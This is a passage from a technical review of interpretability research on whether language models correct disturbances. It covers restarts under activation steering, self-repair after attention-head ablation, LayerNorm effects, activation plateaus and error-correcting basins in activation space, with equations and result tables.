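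In the first of two controls, McKenzie and colleagues took the opening 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic responses and prefilled the same model with them, this time without steering. The unsteered model restarted in 7.0 to 13.5 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 per cent under steering on the same prompts. About 95 per cent of its corrections succeeded, compared with about 50 per cent under steering. Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and the model does not need to detect the steering itself.

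The second control asked whether on-topic text alone keeps a steered model on the subject after a restart. For 447 successful corrections, the researchers compared the relevance of three kinds of steered text:

| Steered text | Average relevance score |
|---|---|
| Continuation with no prefix | 8.7 |
| Continuation after an on-topic prefix of matched length | 30.4 |
| Natural text after the correction | 54.5 |

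The on-topic prefix accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the particular wording of the correction or from an internal mechanism that resists the push. The choice of episodes may also have inflated the last score, since all of them had already counted as successes.

### Is the question a setpoint?

Of the two candidates, resistance to steering looks more like regulation. The controlled variable would be how well the text answers the question, and the prompt would supply the setpoint. The four checks for regulation give a mixed result:

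- The push continues at every token, so a recovery is more than passive fading. How much of the push the loop removes is uncertain, because the clearest scores come from successful cases.
- The correction responds to off-topic text whether steering or a prefill produced it. This is the best evidence of feedback, since a mechanism that measured only the steering would have ignored the prefills.
- Nobody has yet cut the path from the text to the correction. One could stop a steered model from attending to the off-topic text it has written and see whether the restarts disappear.
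- The setpoint test is also missing. Replacing the stored question partway through an answer, as G. and Lindsey did for prefill reports, should make the model restart towards the new question.

McKenzie and colleagues made a partial cut inside the model by setting 26 latents to zero. The activity of these latents differed between matching and mismatched pairs of questions and answers. Zeroing all 26 lowered the rate of successful restarts from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent, whereas the rate was 4.2 per cent when random latents with similar activity were removed. About half of the 26 were no more active on mismatched answers than on matching ones, so the set is not a clean off-topic detector. On 20 new prompts, the rate fell from 5.0 to 3.8 per cent, a difference of only about three responses.

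Even if this is a control loop, it is unreliable. It usually does nothing, and when it acts, it restarts the whole answer instead of making a small correction in proportion to the error. It also works only over a narrow range of steering strengths, because weak steering leaves little to correct and strong steering reduces the text to repetition.

A prompt can make the loop act more often. When the researchers told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself drifting, restarts rose from 7.4 to 31.7 per cent of responses, and successful restarts rose from 3.8 to 14.8 per cent. About half of restarts succeeded in both cases.

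Fine-tuning had a similar effect on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained it on invented answers that went off topic and then corrected themselves, computing the training loss only on the correction. With more of these examples in the training data, the model restarted more often under steering, but its restarts were no more likely to improve the answer.

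## When later layers make up for a removed part, is that feedback?

Removing part of a transformer often does less damage than the part's own contribution would suggest, because later layers change what they add. This effect, called self-repair, happens within a single forward pass, unlike the loop through a model's text. Whether the model is correcting its output for a disturbance, as it appears to be, depends on what the later layers respond to.

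### Measuring the repair

A model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The final residual stream is a sum of contributions, so for a given LayerNorm scale each logit is a sum too. A head's direct effect is its term in the sum for the correct next token. This excludes any effect the head has by passing information to later layers.

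If no later part of the model depended on a head, ablating it would change the logit by exactly the change in its direct effect, ΔDE. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the departure from this:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE.

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If the logit rose by 0.1 instead, self-repair would be 0.6, more than the head's direct effect of 0.5.

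A model can also keep working after damage without any such response, because the same information may reach the output by several routes. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, corrupted some of the numbers in arithmetic sequences and found that small transformers trained only on clean sequences could often still continue them. When they ablated all eight heads in one layer at a time, accuracy averaged over layers stayed close to its usual level. They treat continuing a corrupted sequence as a separate problem from self-repair, since the damage is in the input.

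### From backup heads to ordinary text

Researchers first noticed self-repair in a small grammatical task: completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In a 2023 paper, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced the circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small. Three "name mover" heads attend to the right name and raise its logit. When the researchers ablated these heads, other heads, which they named backup name movers, took over much of the work.

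For the same circuit, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a logit margin of 2.57 in favour of the right name in the intact model. Removing all three name movers reduces that margin by only 0.28, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68.

Also in 2023, McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, a larger language model, and called the resulting compensation the "Hydra effect". They also found that some late MLP layers partly erase what earlier layers have written. McDougall and colleagues then explained part of the backup behaviour by copy suppression. One head in GPT-2 Small attends to earlier appearances of the token the model is about to predict, and lowers that token's logit. When the name movers are removed, the prediction is weaker, so the head lowers the logit by less. This head and a second negative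 head accounted for 39 per cent of the self-repair in the task.

Rushing and Nanda asked whether the effect extends beyond such narrow tasks. They ablated single heads in several model families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama, on samples of ordinary training text (a million tokens for Pythia-1B). They focused on the 2 per cent of tokens where each head had the largest direct effect, to avoid averaging over text where the head does nothing.

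Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the model barely compensated for the missing head, and on others it did better without it. For some heads, the size of the direct effect hardly predicted how much ablating the head would hurt performance. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear mechanism.

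### The part that LayerNorm plays

Some of this repair occurs even when no head or neuron responds. Before the output matrix reads the final stream, LayerNorm divides the stream by its spread, *S*. Ablating a head changes the spread to *S*′. If the head is so late that nothing else can respond, the new logit is

(*S*/*S*′) · (logit + ΔDE).

Subtracting the old logit gives the change:

Δlogit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) · logit + (*S*/*S*′) · ΔDE.

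If the logit is 10, the direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio *S*/*S*′ is 1.02, the first term is 0.2 and the second is −0.51. The logit then falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, and the formula gives a self-repair of 0.19 even though no component has responded.

The ratio tends to exceed 1 because a useful head often writes in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it shrinks the stream. Rushing and Nanda checked this for one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio was above 1 on 91 per cent of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, on 99 per cent when they used its average output, and on all of them when they used zero. Across many layers and models, LayerNorm made up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. They had to cap each token's figure between 0 and 100 per cent to get a usable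 average, which they regard as a rough guide.

This mechanism depends mostly on how large the logit already was, and it does not target the loss. If the logit in the example were 2 instead of 10, the same ablation would produce a repair of only 0.03. LayerNorm would also enlarge the logits of wrong tokens by the same 2 per cent.

Some neurons affect the output mainly through this division. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) mentions entropy neurons among the components known to damp a model's confidence. An entropy neuron writes mostly in directions that the output matrix maps almost to zero, so it hardly changes any logit directly, but it lengthens the residual stream. If the stream has length 4 and the neuron adds 3 at right angles to it, the length becomes 5, and LayerNorm shrinks every logit to 0.8 times its previous size. A lead of 2 logits between two tokens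 drops to 1.6. If those are the only two tokens, the more likely one's probability falls from 0.88 to 0.83.

An entropy neuron could be part of a confidence regulator, but only if it becomes more active because the residual stream it reads already favours one token too strongly. Its damping effect alone can't establish that. A researcher could test for it by sharpening the prediction in an earlier layer and checking whether the neuron's activity rises.

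### Opposition that eases off

Rushing and Nanda also found components whose output does change. Suppose an early head adds *x* to the correct logit and a later neuron, which reads the head's output, adds −0.7*x*. Removing the head also removes the neuron's −0.7*x*, so the logit falls by only 0.3*x*, and the formula counts the other 0.7*x* as self-repair. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

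A few neurons often do much of the compensating. For one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in its layer, made up for at least 10 per cent of the head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. But the important neurons vary with the text. In one test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16 per cent of tokens. Roughly 40 per cent of the final layer's neurons also changed by small amounts that largely cancelled out, so the few strong neurons are only part of the explanation.

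"Repair" overstates what the neuron in the example does. It reduces every change in *x* to 30 per cent of its size, including improvements. It also subtracts 0.7*x* on every prompt in the intact model. If it is a regulator at all, its setpoint is zero rather than the right answer.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated this easing of opposition from other kinds of repair. They ablated heads that retrieve the right name in the Mary-and-John task, and accounted for the loss at the output, *H*, as

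*H* = *D* − *R* − *B* − *N*.

*D* is the direct contribution of the ablated heads, *R* is the amount by which copy-suppression heads subtract less, *B* is the net change in all other heads and MLP layers, and *N* is the effect of the final normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, ablating the ten strongest retrieval heads produced 0.97 logits of repair. The copy-suppression heads contributed 0.32 and the other heads and MLP layers 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation.

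The balance changed with model size. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. These are the results for the smallest and the largest:

| Measurement | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression in the intact model, as a share of the right name's lead | about 25% | about 5% |
| Repair after losing 0.5 logits of direct contribution | about 0.55 | about 0.12 |
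| Share of that loss remaining after suppression eases | about 27% | nearly 90% |
| Share of the remainder that other heads offset, at a loss of about 0.8 logits | about 80% | about 9% |

The smaller model compensated for slightly more than it had lost. Each component acts once and has no access to what later ones will add, so nothing inside the forward pass stops their combined response from going too far. The trend toward less repair in larger models also appeared in a second model family, OPT, but these results all come from one retrieval task, so they don't show that large models repair less in general.

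The small models may use suppression to correct a prediction even when no part has been removed. Gupta and colleagues applied the output matrix to the stream after every layer, which gives a rough reading of the prediction at that depth. In the four smaller models, the right name's average lead rose above its final value and then fell, while in the two largest it was highest at the output. The researchers suggest that suppression develops to correct this overshoot. Overshoot and suppression broadly rose and fell together during training, which fits the idea, but the researchers only observed training checkpoints and did not create an overshoot to see whether suppression followed.

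### Finding a backup that looks idle

Backup heads are hard to find because they may do almost nothing in the intact model. Suppose head A writes 1 and head B writes 1 minus A's output. Normally B writes 0, so removing B changes nothing. Removing A changes nothing either, because B then writes 1. Only removing both reveals that B matters. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfect backup and a component that does nothing can have identical activity, gradients and ablation effects in the intact model.

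Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore measures each candidate twice:

1. Ablate the candidate in the intact model, and record the change in the logits.
2. Ablate the known main components, and take the result as a new starting point.
3. Ablate the candidate as well, and record the further change.
4. Subtract the size of the first change from the size of the second.

A high score means the candidate became more important after the main components were removed. Gong and colleagues measure the size of a change in the logits by its variance across tokens, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model, and then average over prompts. The method does not use the correct answers to the prompts.

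They tested it on GPT-2 Small. Given the three name movers as the known components, the task was to find the eight documented backups among 141 candidate heads. The table reports AUC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other candidate, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | State of the model | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating one head at a time | Intact | 0.603 |
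| Best attribution method | Intact | 0.665 |
| Size of a head's ablation effect | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Both, compared | 0.941 |

Removing the name movers and then looking for important heads does not work nearly as well, because many heads matter both with and without the name movers. Even the best ranking places some other heads among the backups near the top. Its average precision, a stricter measure when few items are correct, was 0.557, compared with 0.098 for the best attribution method. A simpler comparison of each head's direct contribution before and after the ablation reached an AUC of 0.971, but it requires knowing which two names compete.

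Gong and colleagues then tested whether the responding heads produce the repair. They removed the name movers and froze the eight documented backups at their outputs from the intact model. The correct name's lead fell by a further 0.57 logits. It fell by 0.90 when they instead froze the top eight heads in their own ranking, and by 0.27, with a wide margin of error, when they froze eight random heads.

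They also held LayerNorm's scale at its values from the intact model. If rescaling had produced the apparent backups, the AUC should have dropped, but it rose to 0.983. The documented backup heads kept about 80 per cent of their growth in importance, while other heads lost most of theirs.

Their most informative test for feedback was to remove the wrong heads. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they selected the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and size of the change to the output. With these sets as the known components, the method ranked the documented backups no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.40. The backups thus seem to respond to the absence of particular heads rather than to poor performance in general. Alternatively, some of the wrong sets may have included heads that the backups need.

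The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. In 12 further tests covering four kinds of head, the score agreed with a separate measure of repair, based on freezing, in 11, but the average correlation was only 0.12. Gong and colleagues also used the method in eight other models to extend circuits of induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. The added heads did better than random heads in all eight models, but better than each model's next-strongest induction heads in only five.

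### Is the opposition already there?

The imaginary backup B could work in two ways that an ordinary ablation cannot distinguish. Its output might always equal 1 − A, or it might switch on only when A falls below some threshold, such as 0.4.

| Output of A | B on a line | B as a switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

Full removal lets us compare only the first and last rows, which are the same for both, so Ahmad and colleagues weaken a component gradually. They argue that self-repair is a reduction in opposition that already exists in the intact model, and that nothing switches on.

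They gave four instruction-tuned models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, statements to judge true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. The researchers set these core neurons to chosen values between and beyond their activity on the two statements. If a neuron's activity is *a* on the current statement and *a*′ on its partner, its midpoint is *m* = (*a* + *a*′)/2 and its contrast is Δ = *a*′ − *a*. Setting the neuron to a value *v* amounts to a dose of

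λ = 2(*m* − *v*)/Δ.

A dose of 1 leaves the model intact, 0 removes the difference between the statements, and −1 gives the neuron its activity on the partner. For example, if the neuron's activity is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the false partner, then *m* = 2, Δ = −2 and λ = *v* − 2. The usual ablation sets the activity to zero, which is a dose of −2, so it does more than remove the difference and pushes the neuron well past its value on the false statement. The same ablation would give a different dose for a different pair of statements. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that this contributes to the noise in earlier results.

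Next they measured how much each later unit contributed to the verdict at each dose. A unit here is a neuron or another fixed output direction in the weights. To measure its contribution, they replaced its activity with the value it had on the partner statement, under the matching dose, and recorded how much of the correct answer's lead disappeared. For doses between −1 and 1, they propose a law:

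*E*(λ) = own + γλ.

The intercept, own, is the unit's contribution when the core signal is absent, and γ is its fixed response to that signal. A unit with a negative γ is a counterweight, which opposes the verdict less as the core weakens. A unit with a positive γ is a relay, which passes the core's signal on. One neuron in Mistral-7B has an average intercept of −0.39 and a γ of −0.40, so the law gives contributions of −0.79 in the intact model, −0.39 at the midpoint and about zero at full reversal. Someone running an ablation study would see a large rise in the neuron's contribution and call it repair, but over this whole range the neuron has only stopped opposing the answer.

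Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The researchers chose the units because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so these proportions may not hold for other units. The same opposition appeared in the base models, so instruction tuning did not create it.

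In the main test, Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the results of new experiments at ½ and −½. The lines explained 65 to 91 per cent of the variation in the new measurements, depending on the model. This is good evidence against an abrupt switch in these units, but weaker evidence for a straight line, because a more flexible curve through the original points had only about a sixth of the line's misfit. Beyond a dose of −1, most responses level off and the law no longer applies.

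They also tested the law on GPT-2 Small's name-moving circuit, varying two of the three name movers. Seven of the ten later heads in the published circuit followed it, and all seven were counterweights, including five of the backup name movers. The copy-suppression head had the steepest slope, −0.89, compared with −0.13 for the next. Of the other three heads, two barely responded. The third, the other negative head, had a curved response that became nearly straight when the researchers also controlled the copy-suppression head, so the curve came largely through that head.

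LayerNorm explains little of this. It accounted for at most 4.5 per cent of the change in the three neurons that Ahmad and colleagues checked most closely, and its rescaling can't explain why opposition turned into support at large doses. This is consistent with Rushing and Nanda's figure of about 30 per cent, because deleting a head usually shrinks the residual stream, while replacing a neuron's activity with its value on another statement doesn't necessarily do so.

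The fixed coefficient also has some basis in the weights. Units whose input weights matched the core's output direction more closely tended to have larger slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. The match does not predict the slope's sign, and it predicts a unit's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicts the slope's size.

The law covers two narrow tasks, each with a single answer token. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that other units might activate only after an ablation. On the name-moving circuit, though, their results are consistent with those of Gong and colleagues, because a backup can be nearly idle in the intact model and still follow a line. The imaginary B does this in the column headed "B on a line".

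### The case for and against calling it feedback

Self-repair within a forward pass is not feedback in the strict sense, because no signal returns to the removed head. The layers also have separate weights, so a researcher cannot treat them as one repeated step.

The answer is less clear if the variable is a quantity in the residual stream instead of the head's output. Let *y*ₖ be the lead of "Mary" over "John" after layer *k*. Layer *k* + 1 can read this lead and add something that changes it. If the layer pulls the lead towards a value *r*, then

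*y*ₖ₊₁ = *y*ₖ − *K*ₖ(*y*ₖ − *r*).

Suppose *r* is 3, the lead is 2 after an ablation, and three later layers have gains of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The shortfall of 1 shrinks to 0.5, then 0.35, then 0.28. The shortfall follows the equation of a control loop, with depth in place of time. Engineers still call a controller feedback when its gain changes at each step, as the gain does here from layer to layer. The process resembles a loop because several layers measure the same quantity and correct it towards the same value.

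This reading is compatible with a fixed coefficient. The thermostat's *K* is also fixed, at 0.5, and the thermostat always opposes departures from its set point in proportion to their size. Ahmad and colleagues have good evidence against a backup that turns on only when a part is removed, but proportional control is always active. Their law doesn't settle whether a counterweight responds to the core's own signal, which would make it feedforward compensation, or to the lead that the signal helps produce, which would make it feedback.

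Copy suppression is the best candidate for a response to the lead, because a copy-suppression head attends to whichever token the model currently predicts most strongly. Gupta and colleagues cite an experiment in which McDougall and colleagues replaced what the retrieval heads add to the suppressors' input with a neutral value. The suppressors then attended about equally to both names, so which name they target depends on what they read from the residual stream. However, suppression reduces the lead, and no experiment has found that it pulls the lead towards any value other than zero.

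Rushing and Nanda discuss a broader idea, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the stream holds a draft of the answer and many layers each act to reduce its remaining error. Under this hypothesis, a later head that could move the right name into place does so only if an earlier head hasn't. Backup name movers move names in other text, and they also do so in this task if they receive the stream that the name movers normally read.

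Rushing and Nanda also made a loop by hand, adding a head's output to the stream that feeds the same head and running the model again. For one head in GPT-2 Medium, the more of this output they added, the smaller the head's direct effect became. This "self-repressing" head responds to its own output as negative feedback would require, but the loop exists only in the experiment, because in a normal pass a head's output can reach only later components. The result still suggests that heads can write a signal that the work is done, which similar heads in later layers could read. Other heads reinforced themselves instead, and some showed a mixture of both.

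Rushing and Nanda informally observed that heads with basic functions, such as attending to the previous token, don't seem to have backups, which counts against the hypothesis. The wrong-heads control by Gong and colleagues is stronger evidence against any general correction of errors, because similar damage from other sources did not trigger the same backups. The evidence so far fits a collection of specific responses, some of which may depend on a shared quantity. Nobody has shown several layers in turn correcting that quantity towards one value.

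### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The missing experiment would change the lead without changing the head that normally produces it. A researcher could add a vector to the stream between a name mover and a later head, in the direction that favours "Mary" over "John" in the output matrix. This separates three possible responses in the later head:

| Experiment | A switch that waits for the name mover to fail | Proportional opposition to the name mover's own signal | Proportional correction of the lead |
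|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the name mover's signal | No response | Half the usual response | Half the usual response |
| Leave the name mover intact and raise the lead with a vector | No response | No response | Pushes the lead down |
| Remove the name mover and restore the lead with a vector | Full response | Full response | No response |

("Usual" and "full" refer to the response when the researcher removes the name mover and does nothing else. The switch in the table has a threshold below half the normal signal.)

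The dose experiments cover the first row but not the other two, because changing the core neurons alters both their own signal and the lead. Ahmad and colleagues also used a learned perturbation that moved many of the same units, but it acted at every layer, so it could not separate the signal from the lead either.

If the later head did not respond to the added vector, the result would be hard to interpret, because the head might read the lead from a different direction in the stream. The researcher should first find a direction that changes the head's behaviour, and keep the push within the range that ordinary text produces. Pushing the lead both up and down would also help to find a setpoint. A head that corrects towards 3 should add to a lead of 2 and subtract from a lead of 4, whereas a plain suppressor would subtract from both.

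A head that passes these tests corrects the lead once. To look for something closer to a loop, the researcher could push the lead at one layer and record it after each later layer, then repeat the run with the later components frozen at their normal outputs. The difference between the pushed and normal runs would drop once if a single head opposed the push, but would shrink over several layers if the correction were repeated. In the repeated case, freezing any one of those layers would remove only that layer's share of the correction.

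## Do disturbed activations return towards their normal course?

A gentler experiment than ablation perturbs the residual stream slightly at an early layer and measures how far it is from its normal value near the last layer. If later layers correct errors in general, and not only the loss of particular heads, this deviation should shrink as it passes through them.

### Rotating an activation

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, run the experiment as follows:

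1. Give the model a short text and record the residual-stream vector *a* of the last token at layer 2.
2. Choose a direction *d* of length 1 at right angles to *a*, and rotate *a* towards it by an angle α without changing its length: *a*(α) = cos α · *a* + sin α · |*a*| · *d*.
3. Put the rotated vector back into the model and let the remaining layers run.
4. At the second-to-last layer, measure the distance between the disturbed stream and the undisturbed one.
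5. Repeat with larger angles.

Rotating a vector by 10 degrees adds a perpendicular component 17 per cent as long as the vector and shortens the component along the original direction by only 1.5 per cent. At 40 degrees, these figures are 64 and 23 per cent.

Small angles have little effect, but past some threshold the distance rises steeply. The flat stretch before the threshold is called an activation plateau. In an early version of the experiment on GPT-2 Small, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, found that the model's predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. They found this plateau for activations from real text but not for random vectors. They warned that the explanation might be trivial, for instance that GPT-2 behaves oddly on unusual inputs.

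Plateaus seem to be specific to real activations. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) tested artificial activations built from the latents of a sparse autoencoder and found that even the most realistic ones had less pronounced plateaus than real activations. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) found that the stable regions appear during training and become sharper with more training and in larger models.

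### Four explanations for a plateau

Every layer adds to the stream, so a displacement travels upwards unchanged unless the layers change what they add. Suppose a push displaces the stream by a length of 1. There are at least four reasons why it might seem to have no effect:

- Active correction: later layers add something that points against the displacement. If each removes a fifth of it, 0.11 is left after ten layers.
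- Saturation: the neurons that read the push are on a flat part of their response curves, so they add the same as before.
- Dilution: the stream grows around the displacement. If its length goes from 10 to 100, a displacement of 1 turns it by 5.7 degrees at first and by 0.6 degrees at the end, although nothing has removed the displacement.
- Plain insensitivity: no later layer reads that direction.

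If each explanation acted alone, the results would differ:

| Measurement | Active correction | Saturation | Dilution | Insensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the displacement | Shrinks | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Angle between disturbed and undisturbed streams | Shrinks | Unchanged | Shrinks | Unchanged |
| Effect of a much larger push | Sudden, if it overwhelms the correction | Sudden | Gradual | Still none |

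The sharp edge of a plateau suggests that dilution or insensitivity is not the whole explanation, but it does not distinguish correction from saturation. A flat curve near the end of the model also does not prove that the displacement has shrunk. In one of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's examples, the distance eventually rose to about 280, and on a graph with that scale, an uncorrected displacement of 5 would look like zero.

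Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, traced the effect to particular components of GPT-2 Large. They took two prompts, A and B, that differed only in the last token, blended their early activations in varying proportions, and measured

relative distance = (distance to A) / (distance to A + distance to B).

For some pairs of prompts, this measure rose steadily as the blend moved from A to B. For others it stayed near 0, jumped, and then stayed near 1, and the jump became sharper with each further layer. When the researchers froze the output of every MLP layer at its average over all the blends, these plateaus disappeared. Freezing the attention outputs made little difference. The plateaus also remained in a version of the model that others had fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm.

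This shows which components produce the plateaus, but not how. If A and B are 10 apart and a blend lies 2 from A, its relative distance is 0.2. That figure drops to 0.04 if later layers move the blend to within 0.4 of A while A and B stay 10 apart. It also drops to 0.04 if the blend stays 2 from A while A and B move to 50 apart. This second case requires no correction, only layers that increase the difference between the prompts. Freezing the MLP layers would remove the plateau in either case.

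Shinkle and Heimersheim also found that the MLP layers were most sensitive at the boundary between plateaus. An MLP layer that corrected small pushes would have to respond to them inside the plateau, so this result somewhat favours exaggeration over correction. Still, weak responses in many layers could add up to a correction.

### Why superposition would require error correction

One reason to expect active correction is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than its vectors have dimensions. A feature here is a property of the text, such as its language or the gender of a person in it, that the network represents as a direction. A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold only 4,096 directions that are all perpendicular to one another, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly perpendicular.

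Features interfere with each other because their directions overlap. Two random directions in a 4096-dimensional space typically overlap by about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so each active feature produces a small false reading on all the others. With 64 features active at a strength of 1, the false readings on an inactive feature typically add up to about 0.016 × √64, or 0.125. A layer that computes with these readings passes the errors on, and the next layer adds its own.

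Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim draw on theoretical work by Hänni and colleagues, who conclude that a network computing in superposition must suppress this noise while preserving real features. A simple threshold would do this. For example, a neuron that outputs zero for any reading below 0.3 would remove a false 0.125 but let a true 1 through. The network should then be more sensitive to a push along one feature than to an equally long push spread over several, because each part of the spread push is smaller and so less likely to cross the threshold. They call this feature-specific error correction.

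Plateaus alone are weak evidence for it. A reader commenting on Heimersheim and Mendel's report argued that any model that behaves well on ordinary text and reads information from directions should ignore small variations, with or without superposition. The distinctive prediction is about mixtures.

### Comparing features with their mixtures

To test that prediction, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim push along two directions at once. They scale each direction so that a push of 1 along it alone just reaches the edge of the plateau. A mixture of *x* of the first and *y* of the second then reaches the edge when

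*xᵖ* + *yᵖ* = 1,

where they fit the exponent *p* to the measurements. If *p* is 2, the edge is a circle in these scaled coordinates, and mixtures are as effective as pure directions. As *p* increases, the circle bulges towards a square, in which each direction has a threshold of its own. An equal mixture reaches the edge at a length of 2^(1/2 − 1/*p*):

| *p* | Push needed along an equal mixture |
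|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 2.3 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 1.12 |
| Infinite | 1.41 |

With *p* = 2, a network could not favour every feature under superposition, because its response would depend on a matrix with at most one independent sensitivity per dimension, and there are more features than dimensions. If the sensitivities differed, some mixtures of strong features would also have more effect than a weak feature alone.

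Nobody knows a language model's true features, so the researchers compared candidates with controls. Their main candidates were contrastive directions, the average differences between matched texts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They made 33 of these, for concepts including wealth, tense, natural languages and programming languages, and tested 318 pairs. Each measurement was a median over 30 anchor prompts of five tokens. For Gemma-2-9B, the results were:

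| Type of direction | Average *p* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
| Latents from a sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
| Directions chosen for their large downstream effect | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 |
| Main directions of variation in the activations (PCA) | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 |
| Average differences between unmatched texts | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
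| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

The differences between unmatched texts are the most demanding control, because they lack only the shared concept. The median *p* for contrastive directions was 2.30. Their average *p* also stayed above 2 in five other open models, and when the researchers changed the layers, the threshold or the distance measure. As they rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones, *p* fell steadily to 2.

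This is good evidence that the models treat these directions specially, but the effect is small. At *p* = 2.3, a mixture needs a push only about 5 per cent longer than a pure direction does. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that imperfect candidates make *p* look smaller than it is. They support this with a toy network whose features they know. The network removes noise from its input and uses 1,024 neurons to represent between 4,096 and 16,384 features. Its *p* was between 3 and 3.4 for the true features, but fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them.

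The toy network also shows that *p* can exceed 2 without any mechanism that counteracts errors. Its neurons apply tanh³, which is almost flat around zero and turns an input of 0.1 into 0.001 but an input of 1 into 0.44. Small errors disappear because the neurons barely respond to them (saturation in the sense used above) and nothing carries the errors past the neurons. In a transformer, the residual stream would carry them past, so a flat response would stop errors from spreading but not remove them.

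The exponent is stronger evidence against the other two explanations. Dilution weakens every direction equally, and differences in plain sensitivity disappear when the researchers scale the two directions, so neither predicts a value above 2. The researchers mention another possible explanation, that layers return activations to a curved surface on which ordinary activations lie, without treating any fixed set of directions as features. In preliminary experiments, they also searched for features by maximising *p*, but this found directions that did not otherwise behave like features.

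### Basins in activation space

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, map larger regions of activation space. They start from one activation, follow a full circle of vectors of the same length, and pass every point through one or more layers. The outputs form a closed curve, whose speed at any point is how far the output moves for a small change in the input angle. A basin is a stretch of low speed with faster stretches, called barriers, on either side.

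On a circle passing through two real activations, each activation had its own basin, with a barrier between them. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones generally shared a single basin. Barrier height distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.98 in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B.

Finlayson and colleagues describe the basins as attracting, but they define low speed relative to the surroundings. Activations in a basin can therefore still be moving apart, for example if a small difference grows by a factor of 1.2 there and by a factor of 3 at the barrier. The exaggerated difference between two prompts, described above, would produce the same pattern.

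Their measurements of length are stronger evidence of opposition. Real activations usually get a little longer at each layer, whereas artificial ones get shorter at many layers. A vector shrinks only if the update points partly against it, since even an update at right angles would lengthen it. Such an update is unlikely to occur by chance in thousands of dimensions. After further layers, the artificial activations grow at nearly the same rate as real ones.

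Neither dilution nor saturation alone explains this shrinkage. The result shows that layers oppose some part of an unusual activation, but not that they restore the activation the text would have produced. An artificial activation has no normal course to return to, and two vectors can grow at the same rate while remaining far apart.

### Steering from one basin to another

If a push is large enough to move an activation across a barrier, the layers should no longer bring it back. Finlayson and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B Instruct, which has one basin for refusing a request and another for complying. They asked it why the sky is blue and moved one activation, at the first token of its answer, into the refusal basin. The model refused. Its later activations also fell in that basin, but its input by then included the refusal, which could have kept them there.

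Llama 3.1 8B had separate basins for English, Chinese and Greek. To steer it from English to Chinese, the researchers subtracted the average English activation at layer 16 from the average Chinese one. They then compared ways of choosing how much of this vector to add. Their adaptive method calculates the speed along the steering direction for each activation and stops at the lowest point of the neighbouring basin. These are the results for 10,000 tokens of English text from a source they had not used for tuning:

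| Choice of steering strength | Next token not Chinese | Next token Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Plain difference between the averages | 18.7% | 58.6% |
| Best fixed strength on a separate set of texts | 8.2% | 74.8% |
| Adaptive, lowest point of the basin | 6.6% | 77.9% |
| Best strength for each token, found by trial | 3.9% | 82.4% |

(The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belong to no particular language.)

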